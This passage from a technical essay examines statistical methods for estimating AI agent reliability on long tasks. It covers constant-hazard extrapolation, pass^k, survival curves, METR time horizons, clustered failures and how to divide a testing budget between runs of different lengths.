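With a hazard of 1%, the success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps, and with a hazard of 0.1%, after about 693. Raising single-step accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps a model could keep a running total for in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the formula held, GPT-5 would fail on about 0.01% of steps and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 0.05%. Each model would be more likely than not to get a perfect score on a suite of 1,000 single steps, so the suite would probably not reveal the fivefold difference in the length of task they can handle.

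### Where the extrapolation goes wrong

The formula makes three assumptions:

- The hazard is the same at every step.
- The hazard is the same in every task.
- The agent never recovers, so one wrong step fails the whole task.

Each of the four cases in the table below has a 1% chance of a wrong first step, so each would score about 99% on a large single-prompt suite.

| What happens over 100 steps | Tasks completed |
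| --- | --- |
| Hazard stays at 1% in every task | 37% |
| Hazard rises steadily from 1% to 3% | 13% |
| Half the tasks have no hazard, half have 2% per step | 57% |
| 1% of steps go wrong, but the agent repairs nine errors in ten | 90% |

If the hazard rises during a task, the extrapolation overestimates reliability, as it would for system B earlier or for Mittal's agents following hidden chains. Measuring the average hazard over complete 100-step runs would correct the estimate for 100-step tasks. But if the hazard keeps rising after step 100, the estimated reliability for 200 steps will still be too high.

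Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. In the third case, the average hazard at the first step is 1%, but the success rate is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57.

The extrapolation gives 37% because it assumes that every task has the same risk of failure, when half of the tasks always succeed.

These differences can also make the hazard appear to fall. By step 100, most of the risky runs have failed, and about 88% of the surviving runs belong to the safe half. The hazard among the survivors is therefore about 0.24%, down from 1% at the start, although the hazard in each individual task hasn't changed.

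The extrapolation is also too pessimistic because it ignores recovery. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine of every ten errors, only 0.1% of steps lead to a failed task. In *Failure as a Process*, most of the successful coding runs contained an error that the agent had fixed. Some errors can't be repaired, such as a payment to the wrong person, so an evaluator has to distinguish them from errors that only cause delay.

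These effects can also cancel out. If the hazard rises during each task but some tasks are much easier than others, the formula might predict the overall success rate well at one length and badly at another. A close match at a single length is therefore weak evidence that the hazard is constant.

### Passing the same task every time

Running each task several times from a fresh start shows how much tasks differ. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the customer-service test mentioned earlier, introduced a score called pass^k for this purpose. It is the chance that an agent passes all of k independent trials of a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent passes c of n trials on one task, the estimate for that task is

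C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. For example, eight trials contain 28 possible pairs. If six trials pass, both members pass in 15 of those pairs, so the estimate for k = 2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of single trials on the retail tasks and about 25% of sets of eight. If the trials had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have passed only

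0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02,

or 2% of the sets. If it had always passed some tasks and always failed the others, it would have passed 61% of them. Since the result was well above 2%, the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that always passed a quarter of the tasks, and passed each of the others 48% of the time, would produce both of GPT-4o's scores.

Some of the concentration could come from faulty tasks that no agent can pass. Yao and colleagues tried to prevent this by running each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checking those with low success rates.

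Anthropic's figure of 42% for passing all three trials is likewise based on the assumption that every task has the same pass rate. It would be higher if some tasks were easier than others.

GPT-4o's scores are out of date, but newer models can still be inconsistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical work, compared 13 agents on three attempts at each task. In one group of tasks, labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents did not complete a single task with every decision right in all three attempts. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on 11.1% of the tasks.

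On another group of tasks, labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra either passed all three attempts at a task or failed all three. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks than on a group labelled "go", while GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4o's because the tasks and the number of trials are different.

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is inconsistent or that it rarely succeeds. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a later version of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, separates the two by dividing the score for repeated trials by the score for single trials. An agent that always gets the same result on a task has a ratio of 1. GPT-4o's ratio in 2024 would have been about 0.41.

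### Success on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) set out to measure how repeated success changes with task length. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They define reliability as the chance of passing every run, but their main tables report the success rate of single runs.

| Time a person would need | Average success in a single run |
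| --- | --- |
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues claim that success falls faster than a constant hazard would predict. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the short tasks. They treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long, so the predicted pass rate is 0.758⁴, or about 33%, but the model passed 22.2%.

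However, the same calculation gives the opposite result for eight of the ten models. DeepSeek V3, for example, passed 84.8% of the 30-to-120-minute tasks, when the prediction was 74%. A factor of four also seems too small, because a task in that group takes a person at least six times as long as one in the shortest group. With a factor of six, all ten models did better than a constant hazard would predict.

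None of this shows that the hazard falls during a task, because each group contains different tasks. The time a task takes people is also a poor guide to how many steps it needs. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take people as long need 15 to 25. With partial credit, the average software score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average document score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

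GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part of the task in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that one error leads to another. But errors have little time to build up in the first part of a task, so the longer tasks may instead have been harder from the start.

The results do show that scores on short tasks can be a bad guide to choosing a model for long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B did almost equally well on the shortest tasks, passing 74.7% and 75.8%. On the longest, Llama passed 54.5% and Qwen 34.3%.

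### Runs that end before any failure

Real conversations vary in length, and many end without a failure because the user got an answer and left. If a conversation ends at turn 10 without a failure, statisticians call it censored, because the evaluator doesn't know whether it would have failed later.

Suppose an evaluator follows 100 conversations. Ten fail during the first ten turns, and another 40 end at turn 10 without a failure. The remaining 50 continue, and ten of those fail by turn 20. Counting 20 failures in 100 conversations suggests that 80% of 20-turn conversations would finish without a failure. This is too high, because the 40 conversations that ended at turn 10 could not fail after that. Excluding them leaves 40 successes in 60 conversations, or 67%, which is too low because it ignores their ten turns without a failure.

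Survival analysis uses each conversation for as long as it lasted. In the first ten turns, 90 of 100 conversations avoided failure. In the next ten, 40 of 50 did. The estimated chance of getting through all 20 turns is therefore

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

A Kaplan–Meier survival curve repeats this calculation at every step where a failure occurs and plots the estimated share of runs still free of failure. The hazard can vary from step to step, but the method assumes that conversations that ended early would have gone on to fail at the same rate as those that continued. If people with difficult problems tend to stay longer, the curve will overstate the risk for everyone else.

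*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) presents such curves for eight models in a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on waiting for rewards. At each of 20 steps, the agent could eat one marshmallow and end the run, or keep waiting to get two at the end. Eating counted as failure, and runs that reached step 20 were censored.

Over 84,540 runs, 6.2% of agents ate at the first step, and 82.4% waited until the end. Extrapolating from the first step would have predicted that only

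0.938²⁰ ≈ 0.28,

or 28%, would wait that long. A test of the first step alone would therefore have made the agents look much less patient than they were.

The combined curve mixes eight models and 64 sets of conditions per model, so its shape doesn't show that individual agents became safer as they waited. One condition was whether the agent played a child or an adult, and at any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child. Many of the more impulsive agents ate early, leaving more patient ones in the later steps.

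The shape of the hazard curve also varied between models. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late. Testing a single step would miss the late peak, and a formula with one constant hazard can't describe it.

The experiment demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence about reliability at work, because the models are fairly old and the rules allowed an agent to eat at any time. An agent that "failed" had therefore not broken any instruction.

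### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. They tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related technical work, and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

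Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, would then be a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

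Ord's model predicts the horizon at any success rate from the 50% horizon. The ratio for 80% is

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32,

which gives about 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasonably close to the measured 15. For 99% success, the ratio is about 1/70, so the same model could handle only tasks that take a person about 51 seconds.

A constant hazard would make sense if long tasks consist of many small ones that must all succeed, and if agents rarely recover from mistakes. But Ord presented the fit only as suggestive. He also noted that combining easy and hard tasks could make the overall hazard appear to fall even if it were constant within each task.

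Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which adds one number to describe how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if this number is 1, falls if it is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model. They were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people who had attempted the tasks.

This convinced Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. He also warned about predictions at high success rates. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is only a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time therefore can't learn much from its 50% horizon.

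### Whether the hazard really falls

The conclusion that the hazard falls depends on comparing different tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success curve like METR's can't establish it. Many of these curves could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, with some tasks riskier than others, or even from tasks whose hazard rises. The third case in the table near the start of this section is a simple example.

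Zhao shows that repeated runs can help. Suppose a task has a constant hazard λ per minute and takes a person t minutes. The chance that one run succeeds is e^(−λt), so the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

(e^(−λt))² = e^(−λ × 2t).

This equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The relation holds for any value of λ, so it still holds when tasks have different constant hazards. If the hazard falls during a task, the single run would have to be more than twice as long for the two chances to be equal, and if the hazard rises, less than twice as long.

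Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no good evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the typical leading model, a single run had to be only about 1.3 times as long in the older release and 1.4 times in the newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. The statistical support for this was strongest for the five leading models in the older release, including o3 and GPT-5. In the newer release, that support disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, excluding those with estimated times.

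Something other than a rising hazard could explain these results. A task that takes people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the start. Two runs may also agree because they shared a faulty test machine, which would look like a rising hazard in this analysis. Zhao tried to reduce that risk by comparing runs from different batches, but machines can have the same fault in every batch. The results therefore undermine the claim that the hazard falls but don't establish that it rises.

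All these analyses also depend on how well the time a person needs for a task measures its difficulty for an AI agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human time predicts agents' success well on METR's software tasks. But the relation between time and difficulty varies with task length, so they advise interpreting jumps in the horizon between 2 and 30 minutes differently from jumps elsewhere. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the relation was so weak in one case that METR considered a time horizon meaningless and left that case out of its main analysis.

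Estimates for very long tasks are even less certain. Hamilton had too few results on long tasks to tell whether the Weibull curve or METR's curve was right, so neither reliably predicts performance on tasks that would take a person several days.

Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping it after one part, two parts and so on, with repeated runs at each length. Sinha and colleagues' running totals come close to this design, but each METR task has only one length. Evaluators could also insert errors to measure separately how often an agent recovers and how much an earlier mistake raises the risk of another.

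## How many tests, and how long

To predict how an agent will do on long tasks, an evaluator first needs a failure rate, and showing that a rate is low takes many tests. If a system fails on 1% of steps and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through 299 steps without a failure is

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

An evaluator who runs 299 tests without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, 299 tests in a row would pass at most 5% of the time. If one test fails, the evaluator needs 473 tests in total to make the same claim.

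The same numbers apply whatever the evaluator counts as a test run. To claim that fewer than 1% of 50-turn conversations contain a failure, the evaluator needs 299 clean conversations, or 14,950 turns. Counting the 300 turns in six conversations as 300 tests can give a badly wrong result if failures cluster.

### A chain with two numbers

Salako and Zhao model clustered failures with the two-number Markov chain described earlier, which Klotz introduced in 1973. Its two numbers are the overall failure rate, x, and the chance, L, that a failure is followed by another failure. Failures cluster when L is larger than x.

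The chance of failing after a success follows from these two numbers. In the long run, the system must start failing as often as it stops. Failures followed by a success make up a share x(1 − L) of all steps. If q is the chance of failing after a success, successes followed by a failure make up a share (1 − x)q. Setting the two equal gives

q = x(1 − L) / (1 − x).

Suppose that x is 1% and L is 90%. Then

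q = 0.01 × 0.1 / 0.99 ≈ 0.00101,

or about 0.1%. Failures come in bursts of ten steps on average, with about 990 successes between bursts, so a test of 299 steps can easily fall between two bursts. For n steps to be clean, the first must succeed and each of the others must follow a success with another success, which has a probability of (1 − x)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. For 299 steps, that is

0.99 × (1 − 0.00101)²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.73.

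| | Independent steps | Clustered failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps that fail | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that 299 test steps are all clean | 5% | 73% |
| Clean steps needed to support a claim of under 1% | 299 | about 2,955 |
| Chance that 100 steps in use are all clean | 37% | 90% |

The same clustering that makes the test less informative also makes the product more likely to get through a 100-step task without a failure.

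### Which way the error goes

Strigini and Littlewood describe what happens when someone wrongly assumes that failures are independent. If failures cluster in testing, the estimated failure rate is too optimistic. If they cluster in use, predictions for long stretches of operation are too pessimistic, provided the failure rate per step is right. If they cluster in both, the prediction can err either way.

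The chain supports the second statement. An evaluator who correctly measured a 1% failure rate and assumed that steps fail independently would predict that 37% of 100-step stretches have no failures. The true figure is 90%, because the same number of failing steps falls within fewer stretches.

In *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation* (2000), Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi find that assuming independence overestimates the time between failures when failures cluster. This seems to be the opposite of Strigini and Littlewood's conclusion, but they hold the chance of failing after a success fixed, while Strigini and Littlewood hold the overall failure rate fixed. If the chance of failing after a success stays at 0.1% and clustering is added, the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the average distance between failures drops from 990 steps to 100. Both conclusions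 are right, and which one applies depends on whether the evaluator measured how often failures begin or what share of steps fail.

A test of 299 steps contains about three failures on average whether or not failures cluster, so clustering doesn't bias the estimated failure rate. But when failures cluster, 73% of such tests contain none and the rest contain about 11 on average. Most tests therefore make the system look better than it is, and an error bar that assumes failures are independent is far too narrow.

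These two kinds of test result also support the third statement. Two evaluators can test the same system with the same method and get different results. One who sees no failures in 299 steps may predict that nearly every 100-step task will be clean, which is too optimistic. One who sees 11 failures will estimate a failure rate of 3.7% and predict that only about 2% of such tasks will be clean, which is far too pessimistic.

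The average failure rate itself becomes biased if the evaluator resets the system before every step. Suppose a fresh context puts the system in the same condition as a success does. A suite of single prompts, however large, will then measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% rate in continuous use. Runs of 100 steps from a fresh start would give an average of about 0.91%.

However, the suite's 0.1% failure rate correctly predicts that about 90% of 100-step runs will be clean, because the chance of a first failure is the same at every step of this chain. So with clustering alone, a single-prompt suite can still predict how often runs are free of failure, but it underestimates how many steps go wrong once a failure has begun. If the chance of a first failure also rises during a run, the suite gets both wrong.

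Failures have clustered in real tests of ordinary software. *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2009) describes running 152 tests on Indent, a program that formats code, in the order its developers had given them. A test failed 41% of the time if the previous test had failed and 13% of the time if the previous test had passed. But the program carried nothing over between tests. Each test had the same result in any order, and in 30 random orders there was no longer good evidence of clustering. The failures probably clustered because the developers had put similar tests next to each other.

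Since 27 of the 152 tests failed in every order they were run, the clustering couldn't affect the observed failure rate of 17.8%. A chain fitted to the results gave 18.0%. For the GCC compiler, the fitted chain gave 6.4% and the simple count gave 6.5%. Both differences are much smaller than the chance error in a sample of that size.

The choice of tests made a bigger difference. On a version of an aerospace program with five faults, 15.1% of 10,000 randomly generated tests failed. Other researchers had added 3,555 tests to exercise every part of the code, and about 24% of those failed. The combined failure rate was 17.5%. Allowing for clustering can correct the error bar around that rate, but the rate would still be too high as an estimate for random inputs.

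### When a spotless record lowers confidence

An evaluator usually doesn't know whether failures cluster, let alone the value of L. Bayesian methods can account for this uncertainty by having the evaluator assign a degree of confidence to each possibility and update it as results come in. Salako and Zhao use a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, which asks the evaluator for only a few beliefs and finds the lowest confidence consistent with them.

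A simplified example with three possibilities shows how this can produce a strange result. Before testing, an assessor believes that

- there is a 75% chance that the system is good, failing on 0.1% of steps independently;
- there is a 20% chance that it is bad, failing on 1% of steps independently;
- there is a 5% chance that it is bad and its failures cluster perfectly, so that it has a 1% chance of failing every step of the test and a 99% chance of passing every step.

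The table shows how confident the assessor is, after a series of clean steps, that the system is good. The middle column is for an assessor who has no doubts about independence and puts the whole 25% on the second possibility.

| Clean steps, no failures | Confidence, assuming independence | Confidence, with a 5% doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 100 | 88% | 85% |
| 300 | 98% | 90% |
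| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

The doubtful assessor's confidence rises at first because a clean record makes the ordinary bad system less likely. But even the good system fails occasionally, and it would complete 3,000 steps without failing only 5% of the time. The perfectly clustered system would do so 99% of the time, so a very long clean record becomes evidence for that system over the good one.

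One isolated failure in those 3,000 steps would raise the assessor's confidence from 43% to over 99%, because a perfectly clustered system would have failed on every step or none. In Salako and Zhao's full method, a failure shifts the pessimistic possibility to weaker clustering rather than ruling it out. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after many more successes. Each extra failure considerably increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones.

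Salako and Zhao give two ordinary reasons why test results might cluster perfectly, with an unreliable system passing test after test. The tests may all be easy, or the grader may be missing the failures. An AI judge that can't recognise a certain kind of harmful answer will pass 5,000 of them just as it passes one. More passes from the same judge don't help, so Salako and Zhao say the assessor needs separate evidence to rule out these explanations. For example, the assessor could give the judge answers known to be harmful and check whether it fails them.

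A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on the failure rate. In one example, 100,000 tests have all passed and the assessor wants a limit that holds with 99% confidence. If the assessor assumes the tests are independent, the limit is 0.0047%. If the assessor instead gives clustering a 0.35% probability, the limit rises to 10%.

The effect is much milder if the software might contain no faults, because a perfect program would also produce an endless clean record. Salako and Zhao consider fault-free software possible for a simple reactor protection system, but not for a self-driving car that relies on machine learning, which is the closer comparison for a language model.

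All these figures are worst cases, so an assessor with reason to think perfect clustering is unlikely can justify more confidence. They are most useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on assuming independence. After 100 steps in the table, for example, it hardly does. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* also finds that confidence with and without this assumption is close in the early stages of testing, and stays close for longer when the assessor had strong evidence of reliability beforehand. But if there are a few isolated failures, and the assessor initially believed in clustering at least as strongly as in the system meeting its reliability goal, the lowest justifiable confidence stays at zero however many successes follow.

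The chain is also too simple for many AI systems, because each outcome in it depends only on the last one and the overall failure rate never changes. When the rate does change, Salako and Zhao recommend instead estimating the chance that the system will operate without failure in the future.

### Turns in the same conversation

If an evaluator grades every turn of 50 conversations, each 20 turns long, they get 1,000 grades. But turns in the same conversation share a user, a subject and a history, so they tend to pass or fail together. The grades therefore provide less information than grades for 1,000 independent turns would.

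Survey researchers have a standard correction for this, the design effect. With m observations in each group, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if conversations don't differ in their failure rates and 1 if all the turns in a conversation get the same grade. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is

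1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7,

and the 1,000 turns are worth about 1,000 / 6.7 ≈ 149 independent ones. The error bar is wider by the square root of 6.7, about 2.6. A score of 98% plus or minus 0.9 percentage points becomes 98% plus or minus 2.2.

Making the conversations longer barely helps, because a conversation of any length gives at most as much information as 1/ρ independent turns, about 3.3 here. Doubling the length of all 50 conversations raises the equivalent number of independent turns from 149 to 157, while doubling the number of conversations raises it to 299. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar limit when language models judged the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, so asking an AI judge repeatedly adds very little.

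Correlations near 0.3 do occur. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, each of 120 prompts had 20 answers. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. These were repeated answers to the same prompt, not turns of a conversation. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examined 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations and found that ignoring the dependence between turns substantially increased the number of false positives. The dependence differed radically between measures, so an evaluator can't use a value of ρ from a different measure.

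The clustered standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* avoids the need to choose one. If SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of turns, s̄ the average score, and sᵢ and sⱼ the scores of two turns, then

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

The sum covers every ordered pair of different turns from the same conversation. When low scores occur together, the products are positive and the error bar grows. But if every turn passes, the products and the error bar are all zero, so the formula can't measure the uncertainty in that result.

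Single-prompt suites may need the same correction, because their writers often produce many prompts from one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a suite's effective sample size is about 29% of its prompt count. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

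*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also warns that the reduced number of tests is only an approximation when used in other formulas. In the chain of clustered failures, for example, 299 consecutive steps estimate the average failure rate about as precisely as 16 independent ones. Sixteen independent steps would all be clean about 85% of the time, but the true chance that all 299 steps are clean is 73%.

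### Dividing 10,000 steps

If longer conversations add so little precision, an evaluator might conclude that short ones are always the better buy. But a short test can't detect a failure that begins after the test has ended. Suppose an evaluator can afford 10,000 steps, and the system has a fault that never appears before step 40 but appears at that step in 2% of the runs that reach it. Two hundred runs of 50 steps would detect it at least once with a probability of

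1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The last column of the table gives the probability if the fault appears at step 150 instead.

| How the 10,000 steps are divided | Fault at step 40 | Fault at step 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 runs of 1 step | 0% | 0% |
| 200 runs of 50 steps | 98% | 0% |
| 50 runs of 200 steps | 64% | 64% |
| 10 runs of 1,000 steps | 18% | 18% |
| 100 runs of 50 steps and 25 of 200 steps | 92% | 40% |

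For the fault at step 40, the best length is 40 steps, which gives a 99.4% probability of finding it. Runs of 39 steps would never reach it. Since the evaluator doesn't know where faults begin, a mixture of lengths is a reasonable compromise, though it is worse than the best single length for either fault.

The thousand-step runs do badly because the fault has only one chance to appear in each run, so 960 of the steps are wasted. If every step from the 40th onward had its own 0.05% chance of failure, long runs would do better than short ones. The probability of detecting a failure would be about 67% with 50-step runs, 98% with 200-step runs and 99% with 1,000-step runs. The 50-step runs would do worst because the first 39 steps of each run would be safe.

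Software testers have faced the same choice. Andrews, Groce and Weston (2008) found that the length of random tests greatly affects how well they work, both in simple models and in a large case study of flight software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Longer runs are also harder to diagnose when they fail, because someone has to work out which of the many steps mattered, and the same is true of AI agent transcripts.

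### The case for short prompts

The best reason to keep using single prompts is that they cover more topics with the same number of responses, which makes them more likely to catch some failures. Suppose a model gives a bad first answer on one topic in 1,000. A suite of 10,000 prompts on different topics will almost certainly include at least one of these topics. Two hundred conversations of 50 turns, each on a single topic, also produce 10,000 responses but have only an 18% chance of including one.

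Counting responses also understates how much long runs cost. If each turn adds the same amount of text and the software resends the whole conversation every time, the model processes about 25 times as much text in the 200 conversations as in the 10,000 single prompts, and about 500 times as much in ten runs of 1,000 steps. Compaction and discounts for repeated text reduce the difference, but conversations also need a simulated user, and agents need a simulated environment. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that reliability has to be considered alongside the cost of obtaining a successful result. The cost of testing matters too, because developers may run an expensive suite only before a release instead of after every small change to a model.

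Single prompts are also easier to repeat and grade. Every version of a model can receive the same input, whereas a simulated user may take the conversation in a different direction with each version after the first reply. A grader judges one response and doesn't have to decide which of 50 turns caused a failure or whether a later correction makes up for an earlier mistake. A person can then check the grader's decision in a minute.

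Testing two versions on the same inputs also makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose an old version passes 980 of 1,000 prompts and a new one passes 970. If each version had received its own random set of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points, so a gap of one point could easily be chance. Now suppose both versions received the same prompts and both failed 18 of them. The old version also failed two that the new one passed, and the new version failed 12 that the old one passed. The standard error, calculated from these 14 disagreements, is about 0.37 points. The gap is now 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the new version is worse.

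According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Wang showed in 2025 that this kind of pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful. *Who Gets Named* points out that when every model answers every prompt, differences between prompts make the comparison more precise, so widening the error bar to account for correlation from grouping would correct in the wrong direction. An evaluator can also pair conversations by giving both versions the same starting scenario, but the conversations soon diverge, so the two results have less in common and pairing usually helps less.

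Precision doesn't help if the versions differ only in later turns, as systems A and B do. But an evaluator can divide the 10,000 steps between tests of different lengths, such as 2,000 single prompts and 160 conversations of 50 turns. Compared with using every step for conversations, this would lower the chance of detecting the fault at step 40 from 98% to 96%, and raise the chance of finding a topic with bad first answers from 18% to 88%.
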